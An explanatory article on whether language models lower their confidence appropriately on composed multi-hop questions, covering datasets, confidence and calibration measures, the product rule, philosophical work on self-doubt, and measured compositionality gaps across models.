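# Does a language model's confidence fall appropriately when a question requires combining facts it knows?

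## What is a composed question, and how is a model's confidence measured?

A composed question is one whose answer requires joining two or more separate facts. For example, "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" combines the questions of who directed *Jaws* (Steven Spielberg) and when he was born (1946). Researchers call each fact lookup a hop, so this is a two-hop question. They call Spielberg, the unstated intermediate answer, the bridge entity. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often answer both parts correctly but get the composed question wrong.

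Suppose a model wrongly takes the director to be George Lucas and replies "1944", the year Lucas was born. The year is plausible, so a reader who doesn't already know the answer can't tell from the reply that it is wrong. The model's confidence might warn them. If it drops when the model is likely to be wrong, the reader knows to look the answer up or not use it, but they get no warning if it stays as high as it was for the two easy parts.

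### Hops, bridges and known facts

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) write each fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object. One of their examples joins (Superstition, singer, Stevie Wonder) to (Stevie Wonder, mother, Lula). If each relation is a function, the answer to the composed question is mother(singer(Superstition)). The prompts "The mother of Stevie Wonder is" and "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" have the same correct completion, but the second also requires knowing who sings the song. Such pairs are useful because any difference in a model's accuracy or confidence between them must come from the extra hop or its wording.

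A question can have more than one bridge. "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?", from *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021), has two, Belfast and Northern Ireland, and its answer is the pound sterling. *MuSiQue* also includes questions with branches, where one hop depends on the results of two others. A bridge can be a number instead of a person or place, such as 86 in "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?", an example from *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026).

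Some questions look composed but can be answered without combining facts. Trivedi and colleagues describe one that asks for the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. The accompanying text mentions only one person known for a satirical novel, so a model can answer without working out who the author is. Neither a correct answer to such a question nor high confidence in that answer is evidence that the model combined facts.

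Three datasets recur in this research. Trivedi and colleagues built MuSiQue, which has about 25,000 questions of two to four hops, by combining single-hop questions, and they published those single-hop questions with it. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) had crowd workers write the about 113,000 questions in HotpotQA from Wikipedia articles. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) presents 2WikiMultiHopQA, which has 192,606 questions generated from templates, each with its chain of facts. All three datasets include paragraphs that contain the answers.

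Whether the prompt includes those paragraphs changes what a test measures. In a closed-book test, the model has only its weights to rely on. These are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold whatever the model can recall unaided. Other tests put the facts in the prompt, so the model has to find and combine them but doesn't have to recall them. *SynthWorlds* (2025) uses both conditions, and adds questions about a made-up world that no model could answer from its weights.

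In a closed-book test, low confidence may come from poor memory of one fact or from difficulty combining two. Memory matters much less when the text is supplied. For instance, *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) gives models MuSiQue questions with the paragraphs and instructs them to use nothing else, so its measurements reflect reading more than recall.

A closed-book test also needs a rule for when a model "knows" a fact. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) introduced a widely used rule called SliCK in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They put each question to a model under ten different prompts, each containing four worked examples. For each prompt, they collected one answer with randomness switched off and sixteen with it on, then checked them all against the answer key. A fact is "Unknown" if no answer is ever right and "HighlyKnown"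 if every answer without randomness is right. "MaybeKnown" is one of two grades in between. It applies to the capital of Toledo District, in Belize, because their model sometimes gave the right answer, Punta Gorda, and sometimes Belmopan.

Under such a generous rule, a model counts as knowing facts that it gets right only occasionally. It can then miss a composed question because it failed to recall either of the two facts, even if it had no trouble combining them. The measured compositionality gap, the share of composed questions that a model misses although it answers their parts correctly, therefore depends on how strict the rule is.

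It also matters whether the model reasons in writing before it answers. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) used two kinds of prompt. One asks for an immediate answer, "without any other text before or after", and the other asks the model to work step by step, which researchers call chain of thought. When asked who is married to the performer of "Imagine", a model working step by step first writes that the performer is John Lennon, then uses that name to find his spouse. A model that answers immediately has to produce "Yoko Ono" without first writing Lennon's name, so any use of Lennon happens inside the network, where readers can't see it.

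Many recent models reason in writing by default, and this can be hard to prevent. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, for example, has no setting that turns reasoning off. Greenblatt worked around this by writing the start of the model's reply, and counted any response that still included reasoning as wrong.

### Three ways to read confidence

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software running the model picks one. The software can always take the most probable token or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is.

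Stated confidence is the easiest kind to collect. After the model answers "1946", the researcher asks how likely that answer is to be correct and records the reply, such as 90%. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to state its confidence with each answer. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, got chatbots to do this by prompting alone. They asked for the probability either together with the answer or in a second round. They also had the chatbots use phrases such as "Almost certain", which they converted to numbers using a survey of 123 people.

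The method takes one or two calls to the model and works on anything that outputs text. According to *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026), it relies on the model both introspecting accurately and turning the result into a well-calibrated number. The procedure guarantees neither. A model may answer "90%" only because that sort of number tends to follow such a question in the training text.

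Token-probability confidence skips the number that the model writes and reads the probabilities underneath. One might think of using the probability of the answer itself, but that runs into a problem of wording. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, point out that "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer, so a model can be sure of the man while its probability is spread over many ways of naming him. Their solution was to show the model its own proposed answer, ask whether it is (A) True or (B) False, and read off the probability of each option. They call the result P(True). Many later papers use this version:

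confidence = P(True) / (P(True) + P(False))

Suppose that, after seeing "1946", the model gives "True" a probability of 0.60 and "False" 0.15. The remaining 0.25 goes to tokens such as "The" or "Yes", which begin other replies. Dividing 0.60 by 0.75, the combined probability of "True" and "False", gives a confidence of 0.80. Without the division, the score would drop whenever the model was more likely to phrase its verdict differently, which has nothing to do with the birth year. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) applies the same correction to any fixed set of permitted answers. The formula still fails if the reply does not start with one of the two words, so *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* (2026) includes a variant that searches the whole reply for "True" or "False".

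This measure needs only one short extra call, but it requires access to the probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide. Tian and colleagues had to estimate them by asking the true-or-false question repeatedly and counting the replies. P(True) relies on introspection as much as stated confidence does, and it is also biased because models tend to affirm whatever answer they are shown. To counter that bias, *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) also computes P(True) for several wrong alternatives and scores the model's answer relative to them, so an answer scores low if the model would have approved a wrong one, such as 1944, just as readily.

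Sampling agreement measures confidence by how often a model gives the same answer, without asking it to assess itself. The researcher asks the same question many times with some randomness, groups the answers by meaning, and calculates the share that agree. If twelve of sixteen runs give 1946, three give 1944 and one gives 1947, the confidence in 1946 is 12/16, or 75%. Tian and colleagues used a form of this in 2023, with ten samples. Matta and colleagues use sixteen, with a language model to judge which answers match. They call the method SliCK after Gekhman and colleagues, although the original SliCK compares answers with an answer key and so needs questions whose answers are known. The adapted version compares the model's answers only with one another.

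Measuring confidence by sampling assumes that variation between runs reflects doubt about the world, an assumption that Matta and colleagues state explicitly and call sampling faithfulness. But lowering the temperature makes the answers agree more without changing what the model knows. And a model that mistakes Lucas for the director of *Jaws* on every run will answer 1944 all sixteen times and score 100% confidence. Matta and colleagues also leave refusals out of the count, so a model that declined eight times and answered 1946 the other eight times would score 100% too. Sampling also requires more model calls. In *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, each sampling method takes ten samples per question, while stated confidence takes one call.

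When a model writes out its reasoning, its confidence can refer to different things. *Probability Is Not Enough* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates uncertainty about a question from uncertainty about an answer given one particular line of reasoning. Sampling answers with fresh reasoning on each run measures uncertainty about the question. Asking a model to rate its answer while its reasoning is still in view measures uncertainty given that reasoning, including whichever bridge entity it settled on.

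### Scoring confidence against the truth

A model's confidence is calibrated if it matches the rate of success: of the answers given at 80%, about 80% are right. The usual way to measure the shortfall is to sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share correct, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

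ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total number of answers. Zero means perfect calibration. Papers differ in how they calculate the figure, so their results are not always comparable. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of answers in each. Li and colleagues use twenty bins of equal width. Matta and colleagues also use twenty bins, but they square the gaps before averaging and then take the square root of the average, which gives large gaps more weight.

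The Brier score does without bins. It counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and averages the squared difference between that outcome and the confidence, so lower is better. AUROC measures ranking only. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. (The "AUC" in Tian and colleagues' results is something else, a summary of how accuracy changes as the least confident answers drop out.)

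An invented example with six answers, three of them correct, shows how much these scores can differ. Three measures, A, B and C, each assign a confidence to every answer. The calibration error uses ten bins of equal width.

| Answer | Outcome | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 99% | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | right | 98% | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | right | 97% | 50% | 33% |
| 4 | wrong | 95% | 50% | 67% |
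| 5 | wrong | 94% | 50% | 33% |
| 6 | wrong | 93% | 50% | 33% |
| Calibration error (ECE) | | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Brier score | | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| AUROC | | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Measure A ranks the answers perfectly, since every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one. But it is badly calibrated, because average confidence is 96% and only half the answers are right. A reader who takes "95%" at face value will believe answer 4. Someone who had already checked some answers could do much better by learning to distrust any answer that measure A scores below 96%.

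Measure B can't be repaired in this way. It is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every answer the same confidence. Matta and colleagues use the same kind of constant predictor to argue that calibration alone is too weak a test. Measure C is also calibrated, because two of its three answers at 67% are right and one of its three at 33% is right. But it also partly separates right answers from wrong ones, and its Brier score is the best of the three.

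Another weakness of calibration, which Matta and colleagues also stress, is that it depends on the set of questions as well as the model. Suppose a test has 100 one-hop questions, of which a model gets 90 right, and 100 composed questions, of which it gets 50 right. If the model reports 70% confidence every time, its calibration error over the whole test is zero, even though its confidence is 20 points too low on the one-hop questions and 20 points too high on the composed ones. A model can therefore have a good calibration score on a mixed benchmark even if its confidence does not fall at all when it has to combine facts. None of these scores measures how a model's confidence in a question relates to its confidence in the parts, which the product rule of probability ties together.

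## How far should confidence fall when facts must be combined?

When a question requires combining facts, the model's confidence should fall to its actual chance of answering correctly. That chance depends on whether the model has each fact right, whether it combines them correctly, and how likely it is to reach the right answer by luck.

### Doubt about the facts

Suppose a model is 90% sure that Steven Spielberg directed *Jaws* and, if he did, 80% sure that he was born in 1946. In 100 such cases it would have the right director 90 times, and in 80% of those 90 cases it would also have the right year. It should therefore be 72% sure of having both facts right. This is the product rule:

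P(both hops right) = P(first hop right) × P(second hop right, given the first)

Matta and colleagues apply the rule to two-hop questions. They argue that a model's confidence in the whole and in the parts must be consistent even when it is asked about them in separate conversations, just as a person's confidence in "rain" and in "rain and cold" must be consistent when the two questions come on different occasions.

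The usual argument for such rules is about betting. Suppose a gambler is 90% sure of the first fact but 95% sure of both facts together, and will buy or sell bets at those prices. The gambler buys a ticket for 95 cents that pays $1 if both facts are true, and sells one for 90 cents that pays $1 if the first is true. This leaves the gambler 5 cents down, which they can't win back, because whenever the ticket they bought pays out, so does the one they sold.

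The product uses the model's confidence in the second fact given the first, which can differ from its confidence in the second fact alone. The director of *12 Years a Slave* is Steve McQueen, who was born in 1969, but a more famous Steve McQueen, the actor, was born in 1930. A model asked only when Steve McQueen was born may well answer 1930, or split its confidence between the two years. If the prompt adds that this McQueen directed the film, the model may be nearly certain of 1969. Matta and colleagues therefore supply the correct first answer when they measure confidence in the second hop.

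Often a researcher has only a confidence for each hop asked separately. Take two hops at 80% each. Out of 100 questions, the model misses the first hop on 20 and the second hop on 20. If these are the same 20 questions, it has both facts on 80. If the misses never overlap, it has both facts on only 60. The chance of having both facts can therefore lie anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8. Mathematicians call these limits the Fréchet bounds:

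max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(both hops right) ≤ min(a, b)

Multiplying 0.8 by 0.8 gives 0.64, which is correct only if misses on the two hops are independent. In many cases they probably overlap, since a model that can name the director of an obscure film has probably read other things about that director too. The true figure would then be above 0.64. The range of possible values is narrow when the model is nearly sure of each hop and wide for long chains of doubtful facts. Two hops at 0.95 allow 0.90 to 0.95, while four hops at 0.8 allow 0.2 to 0.8.

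People often overestimate the chance that several things will all happen. In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), Maya Bar-Hillel found that most people preferred betting on seven red draws in a row from a bag of marbles that was 90% red, a 48% chance, to betting on one red draw from a bag that was half red. In *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013) had students learn the mix of marbles in several boxes and then estimate the chance of drawing particular marbles from two of them. Students working from memory overestimated by 20 percentage points on average, and those who could see their own estimates for the single boxes overestimated by 8. For most of the students working from memory, a weighted average that gives the less likely event 80% of the weight fitted their estimates better than multiplication did. Under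 this rule, events at 50% and 80% combine to 56%, when the correct figure is 40%. In *The Probabilities of Unique Events*, people's estimates for two events and their combination broke the rules of probability on 56% of trials. But in *Subjective probability is modulated by emotions*, Abel, Schulz and Nelson (2025) found that people judging sequences of three draws from a jar of 90 blue balls and 10 yellow ones overestimated every sequence except three blues, the most likely at 73%. A question that joins well-known facts resembles that exception, because each of its parts is very likely to be right.

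### Adding failed joins and lucky answers

A model can have both facts and still answer wrongly, or lack one of them and still answer correctly. The full formula allows for both:

P(correct) = s·∏a_i + (1 − s·∏a_i)·g

Here a_i is the chance of getting hop i right given that the earlier hops are right, and ∏a_i is the product of those chances. The composition success rate, s, is the chance that the model joins the facts correctly when it knows all of them. The last term, g, is the chance of a right answer when the model has not recalled and joined the facts correctly. Matta and colleagues define success on the whole question as getting both hops right, which amounts to setting s to 1 and g to 0.

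The table gives the chance of a correct answer when each hop has a 0.95 chance of being right. A one-hop question involves no joining, so s does not affect that chance.

| Hops | Open question, perfect joining | Open question, s = 0.5 | Yes/no question, s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.70 |

If a model always joins facts correctly, its confidence should fall only slightly with each hop. If joining fails half the time, confidence should drop by 50 percentage points from one fact to two. Later drops in the table are small because it applies s, the chance that joining succeeds, once to the whole chain. If each join had a 0.5 chance of success, confidence on a four-hop question, which has three joins, should be about 0.10.

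The last column assumes that a model that can't work out a yes/no answer still has an even chance of being right (g = 0.5). Confidence should then fall by about 25 points from one hop to two, half as much as on an open question. Yes/no tests can therefore miss much of the problem, because a model whose confidence falls by 25 points on them may still lower its confidence far too little on open questions.

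Guessing also inflates the measured success rate. A model that knows every fact but can never join them will still get about half of the yes/no questions right. To remove the effect of luck, a researcher can calculate:

s = (share correct when all facts are known − g) / (1 − g)

A model that knows all the facts and gets 75% of yes/no questions right therefore has an s of only 0.5.

### When the whole deserves more confidence than a part

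A model may be right to be more confident in its answer to a composed question than in one of the hops. One question in *MuSiQue* is what currency is used where Billy Giles died. Suppose a model thinks he is equally likely to have died in Belfast or Derry. It should be only 50% sure of the first hop, but it can be almost certain that the answer is the pound sterling, because both cities are in Northern Ireland and use that currency.

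A model may also have memorised the answer to the composed question. Wapakoneta, Ohio, is well known as the birthplace of the first man on the Moon. A model that has often read that phrase might connect it with the town more firmly than it connects Neil Armstrong's name. It could then be right to be more confident in its answer to the composed question than in its answer to the second hop, which asks where Armstrong was born.

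Having few possible answers can have the same effect. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of recalling who directed an obscure film and, if it does, a 90% chance of recalling whether that person is still alive. Its chance of recalling both facts is 27%. But "Is the film's director still alive?" has only two possible answers, so a guess might have even odds of being right. If the model always combines the two facts correctly when it recalls both, and otherwise guesses with those odds, it has about a 64% chance of answering correctly, more than double its chance of recalling the director.

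Matta and colleagues count it as a violation whenever confidence in the whole exceeds confidence in the second hop, because their definition of success excludes lucky answers. g is usually small on open questions with many possible answers, so most large excesses there are probably mistakes, but an excess on a single question doesn't prove a mistake.

### Coherence and calibration

The product rule tests coherence, or whether a model's confidences are consistent with each other. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, give the example of a system that is 70% sure that the evidence supports a claim and 60% sure that it doesn't. Those numbers add up to more than 100%, so a researcher can see that they can't both be right without looking at the evidence. Checking calibration, however, requires the correct answers, because it compares a model's confidence with how often it is right.

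Li, He and Li note that a coherent forecaster, whose probabilities fit together, must expect to be calibrated. For example, they must expect 80% of the claims they give an 80% probability to come true. But that expectation can be wrong, because a model's confidences can be consistent with each other and still all be much too high.

On composed questions, the product rule and calibration differ most when the model knows every fact. Suppose a model has a 99% chance of being right on each of two hops but combines the facts successfully only half the time. The product rule requires a confidence of 98%, but the model will be right on only about 49% of open questions. If it reports 98%, it is overconfident by 49 points, yet a test based only on the product rule would give it a perfect score. The same test would penalize a calibrated report of 49% for being 49 points too low, even though only the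 lower figure shows users that the answer is wrong about half the time.

If the model never answers correctly by luck, the gap between the two standards is (1 − s)·∏a_i, which shrinks as the model becomes less accurate on the individual facts. If accuracy on each of two hops were 60%, the product would be 36% and the success rate 18%, a gap of only 18 points. Questions built from facts the model knows well are therefore the best test of whether its confidence accounts for failures to combine them.

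### Doubt about one's own reasoning

If Spielberg directed *Jaws* and was born in 1946, then the director of *Jaws* was born in 1946. A fully coherent believer can't be less confident in that conclusion than in the two facts together. But such a believer would also always draw the conclusion, and language models sometimes don't. Philosophers have asked how confident a reasoner should be if it knows it makes mistakes.

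In *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?*, Christensen (2007) imagines proving a theorem of logic and checking the proof several times. Coherence requires complete certainty in any truth of logic, but a person who has made mistakes balancing a checkbook shouldn't bet their house against a nickel that the proof is right. Christensen then supposes that a trusted colleague says someone has been drugging people's coffee. The drug makes 99% of those who take it reason badly without noticing. Even someone in the immune 1% whose proof is sound would be irrational to stay certain. Christensen concludes that the ideals of rationality conflict, because coherence requires a certainty that the evidence about one's own fallibility rules out.

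Schechter, in *Rational Self-Doubt and the Failure of Closure*, distinguishes doubt about one's own reasoning from doubt about the facts. In a raffle with 1,000 tickets, one can reasonably believe of each ticket that it will lose, but not that all of them will, because the small risks in the premises add up. Schechter then considers someone who makes a very long series of simple deductions from a single well-supported premise. No risks from different premises can add up here, but the person should still doubt the conclusion because they have probably made a mistake somewhere.

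A model's confidence should therefore fall for two reasons. It may be wrong about the facts, which the a_i terms account for, and it may fail to combine them, which s accounts for. A model that reports the product of its confidences in the individual facts has allowed only for the first.

Schechter discusses an objection, drawing on the philosopher Timothy Williamson, that self-doubt should affect only a belief about one's reasoning. On this view, a model could be 98% confident in "1946" but only 50% confident that it was justified in believing it. Schechter replies with a case from the philosopher Adam Elga. A pilot calculates which way to turn, then realises that the plane is high enough for lack of oxygen to impair a person's reasoning without their noticing. The pilot should become much less confident in the calculated direction itself, even if their reasoning was unaffected. Someone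 deciding whether to rely on a model's answer likewise needs to know how likely the answer is to be right.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes a proposal for making self-doubt coherent, under which people should adopt the confidence they think a maximally rational person would have in their situation. A tired doctor could then coherently believe that their own confidence in a diagnosis is too high. The problem is that even a maximally rational person might not be sure they are one.

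A more direct solution for a language model is to treat successfully joining the facts as one more uncertain event. Its confidence that the answer it gives will be correct is then 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.5, or 49%. This follows the product rule, applied to all three things that have to go right, and matches the model's success rate if 0.5 is an accurate estimate of s.

The size of this extra doubt should depend on the reasoner's record. Schechter quotes David Hume, who tied confidence to "our experience of the veracity or deceitfulness of our understanding" and to the intricacy of the question. In Schechter's example, confidence drops slightly at each step, so the doubt becomes serious only after many steps. A language model that often fails to combine two facts when it answers immediately should lower its confidence sharply after a single step.

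The value of s is also an average over many questions. If a model joins some pairs of facts more easily than others, its confidence should be above 49% for the easier pairs and below 49% for the harder ones.

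## How often do models fail to combine facts they know?

When language models answer immediately, the rate at which they fail to combine facts they know ranges from near zero to near 100%, depending on the model, the number of hops and the kind of bridge entity. Most models do far better if they reason in writing first.

### The compositionality gap

Ofir Press and colleagues named the problem in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022). They generated thousands of two-hop questions about celebrities, pairing facts that a model was unlikely to have read together. One asks for the calling code of the birthplace of Frida Kahlo. They also asked the two parts separately: where Kahlo was born (Mexico) and what Mexico's calling code is (+52). The compositionality gap counts only the questions whose parts the model gets right:

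gap = (both parts right, composed question wrong) / (both parts right)

In tests of the GPT-3 family, which OpenAI offered in several sizes, larger models got more of the single facts and more of the composed questions right. But the share of composed questions they got wrong despite knowing the individual facts stayed at about 40%, so they were no better at combining what they knew.

Press and colleagues also narrowed the gap with a prompt they called self-ask, which has the model write follow-up questions and answer them one at a time before giving its final answer. On the Kahlo question, the model would write "Mexico" before trying to recall a calling code.

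Later papers often count the same failures in a different way. Suppose a model answers 1,000 composed questions with these invented results:

| | Composed question right | Composed question wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts right | 300 | 200 |
| At least one part wrong | 50 | 450 |

By the original definition, the gap is 200 out of 500, or 40%. Some papers divide the 200 failures by all 1,000 questions and get 20%. Dividing by the 650 wrong answers gives 31%. A paper may report only the accuracy, which is 35% here and doesn't separate failures to combine facts from failures to recall them. A reader can't convert one of these figures into another without knowing how often the model got the parts right.

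In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, two-hop questions from HotpotQA along with the two documents that hold the facts. They used English, French, Russian, Arabic and Chinese versions of both, and also asked each part as a separate question. Their highest rate of "compositional failure" was 18%, for Chinese questions with Chinese documents, meaning that the model got both parts right in 18% of the cases where it got the whole question wrong. Because the rate is a share of wrong answers, it doesn't measure how often the model failed to combine facts it knew.

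When one or both documents were in a different language from the question, the rate was at most 11%. For English questions it fell from 14% to 11%, even though the model's answers got worse overall. The lower rate doesn't show that the model combined facts better across languages, because it is a share of wrong answers and can fall just because other kinds of mistakes become more common.

### Right answers without combining facts

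Models can sometimes guess the right answer without combining facts, which makes the gap look smaller than it is. Suppose someone asks a model which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, which hosted the 1984 Games in Los Angeles. A model could work that out from her birth year, but it could also guess the United States because Johansson is American, or because no country has hosted the Summer Games more often.

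In 2024, Sohee Yang, who led the work on prompts about Stevie Wonder's mother, and several colleagues built the SOCRATES dataset from questions like this one. They left out questions whose starting entity and answer might have appeared together in the training text, and questions that models could answer by guessing. The best models combined the facts they knew in about 80% of the remaining questions when the bridge was a country, but in only about 5% when it was a year.

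If a model recalls each of two facts correctly 99% of the time and combines them at these rates, its confidence in the final answer should be about 78% when a country links the two facts and about 5% when a year does.

Balesni and colleagues ruled out shortcuts more thoroughly by making the facts up. They invented 693 couples and trained four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on who was married to whom and where each spouse was born. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. No model could have read elsewhere that Russ's spouse was born in Showing. For 450 of the couples, the training also included the question of where a person's spouse was born, with its answer, so that the models could practice combining the facts. The researchers tested the models on the other 243 couples.

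The models recalled the individual facts perfectly, but their immediate answers to the composed questions were no better than chance. The compositionality gap was therefore close to 100%, even after hundreds of worked examples of the same kind of question.

The models did better when they had learned only one of the facts in this way. In another experiment, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B facts about fictional people, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked questions such as who created her favourite programming language, which required the model to recall a fact about Scala from its original training. Across 17 sets of facts, about 20% of the model's immediate answers were right.

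That 20% is a share of all the questions, including those where the model didn't know both facts. It knew more than 99% of the new facts but only about 65% of the old ones, so it knew both facts for roughly 65% of the questions. If few of its right answers were lucky guesses, it combined the facts in about 30% of those cases. It can't have memorised the answers, because the people don't exist.

Llama 3 8B could also combine two newly taught facts if they had appeared in the same training document or if the prompt contained both. Balesni and colleagues warn that tests using real-world facts can overestimate this ability, because the model may have read the facts together, and that tests using invented facts can underestimate it, because the model may have learned them in an unusual way.

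Meng and colleagues found that a model can get part of a question wrong and still answer the whole question correctly. They had removed every question that the models they tested could answer without reading both documents. Even so, on Chinese questions with at least one document in another language, Gemma failed to name the bridge entity in 33% of the cases where it answered the composed question correctly. The figure was 7% when everything was in English.

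The model seems to have reached these answers using information about the bridge entity that it couldn't produce when asked directly. The document about the bridge entity still contributed substantially to the model's answer, and accuracy on these questions dropped sharply when the researchers added other documents on similar topics. A model that fails on one part when asked directly may therefore do better than chance on the whole question, so its confidence should not always drop to the level of a guess.

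### Immediate answers about well-known facts

Greenblatt's test, from January 2026, requires models to combine well-known facts that few texts mention together. Each question starts with a numerical fact, such as an element's atomic number, the age at which someone died or a state's number of seats in the US House of Representatives. That number identifies something else, such as the element with that atomic number, the US state that joined the union in that position, or the winner of an award in the year 1900 plus the number. Some questions then ask for the state's motto or flower, or the winner's date of birth.

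A three-hop question in this style would ask for the flower of the state whose place in the order of joining equals the age at which Mozart died. Mozart died at 35, West Virginia was the 35th state, and its flower is the rhododendron. Greenblatt designed the questions so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. The models had to answer immediately:

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
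|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance.

The scores for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 come from prompts that added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. These numbers are irrelevant to the answer, but they allow the model more computation before it replies. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two hops and 18% on three, and Opus 4 scored 17% and 5%. The composition success rate therefore depends partly on irrelevant text in the prompt, and a model's confidence would have to depend on that text too in order to match it.

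These figures are shares of all the questions, including any that used facts the model didn't know, so GPT-4's low score may partly reflect missing knowledge. Greenblatt tested one model, Claude Opus 4.5, on the single facts, and it got 99.7% of them right. It still did worse than Opus 4 on the composed questions, so it missed more than two-thirds of the two-hop ones.

Greenblatt's main caveat is that the service relaying Gemini 3 Pro's replies might have hidden some of the model's reasoning. Greenblatt put the chance that this had greatly inflated the scores at a little under 10%. One reason to doubt it is that Gemini still did no better than chance on four-hop questions, which a model reasoning step by step should answer easily.

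In a related experiment, Greenblatt asked models to add two recalled numbers, such as the atomic number of one element and the age at which someone died. Opus 4.5 got 85.7% of these sums right, and Gemini got 89.0%. When the question instead asked for the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, accuracy fell to 7.3% for Opus 4.5 and 36.0% for Gemini. The harder set left out atomic numbers as starting facts, so the two sets don't match exactly. Recalling two facts separately seems much easier for these models than using their sum to look up a third.

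### Testing only facts the model knows

Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, checked every fact for every model. They tested 15 open models, whose weights anyone can download, with reasoning turned off. They built questions from chains of one to six facts in Wikidata, a public database, using 30 relations such as director, founder, father and birth year. To prevent shortcuts, they dropped any chain where Wikidata directly linked two entities that were not neighbours in the chain, or where an entity's name contained the name of a later one. They kept 200 chains of each length.

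They then asked each model for each fact separately and excluded the chains with a fact that model missed. Apart from lucky answers, accuracy on the remaining chains is the rate at which the model successfully combines facts it knows.

They compared three large models in detail: DeepSeek and Kimi, from Chinese companies, and Nvidia's Nemotron. Answering from memory, these models combined two facts 37–64% of the time, a compositionality gap of 36–63%. Press and colleagues found a gap of 40% in GPT-3 four years earlier, although the questions were different. The ideal confidence for these models on a two-hop question is therefore not far from 50%, even when they know both facts.

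Accuracy was at most 12% on four-hop questions and 2–6% on six-hop ones, a steeper fall than if every join had the same chance of success. A model that succeeds at each of the three joins in a four-hop question 64% of the time should get about 26% of these questions right, but even the best of the three models got less than half of that. These models would therefore be overconfident if they estimated their confidence in a longer chain by multiplying the two-hop success rate by itself for each join.

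The models did much better when the prompt contained the facts. Detkov and colleagues replaced every name with an invented one, so the models couldn't rely on memory, and mixed in 16 other chains that used the same relations. All three models got every two-hop question right and at least 94% of the three-hop questions. Kimi's accuracy fell to 81% on four hops, 58% on five and 29% on six. DeepSeek was no better than chance by five hops, and Nemotron by six.

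When the prompt included the real names, the models could use both the text and their memory. They answered 36–71% of six-hop questions correctly, compared with 4–29% using only the text and 2–6% using only memory. The appropriate confidence for the same question can therefore differ greatly depending on whether the prompt contains the facts.

Having the facts in the prompt isn't always enough. Detkov and colleagues also listed the connections in a random network of 50 to 60 points and asked models to name a point a certain number of steps from a starting point. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron could name a direct neighbour 99–100% of the time, but a point exactly two steps away only 9–40% of the time. The points had three connections each on average, so a random guess at a point two steps away would be right about one time in seven, and the lowest score was no better than that. The connections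 in the network all look alike, whereas a Wikidata question specifies which relation to follow at each step, such as "director" and then "birth year".

### Models of autumn 2026

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can combine far more facts without written reasoning than earlier models could. In September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (Subramani, 2026) compared it with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 prompts, most of them composed questions. Subramani made up many of the questions for the test, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training. Subramani told the models to begin their replies with the answer, and OpenAI's software reported no hidden reasoning from either.

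Four of the questions form a series. The shortest takes the inventor whose name Belgrade's airport bears, counts the letters in the surname and asks which element has that atomic number. The other three are the same except that they describe Belgrade in increasingly indirect ways:

| How the question identifies Belgrade | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
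| The same, but with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but with Ulm as the city where Albert Einstein was born | 20% | 0% |

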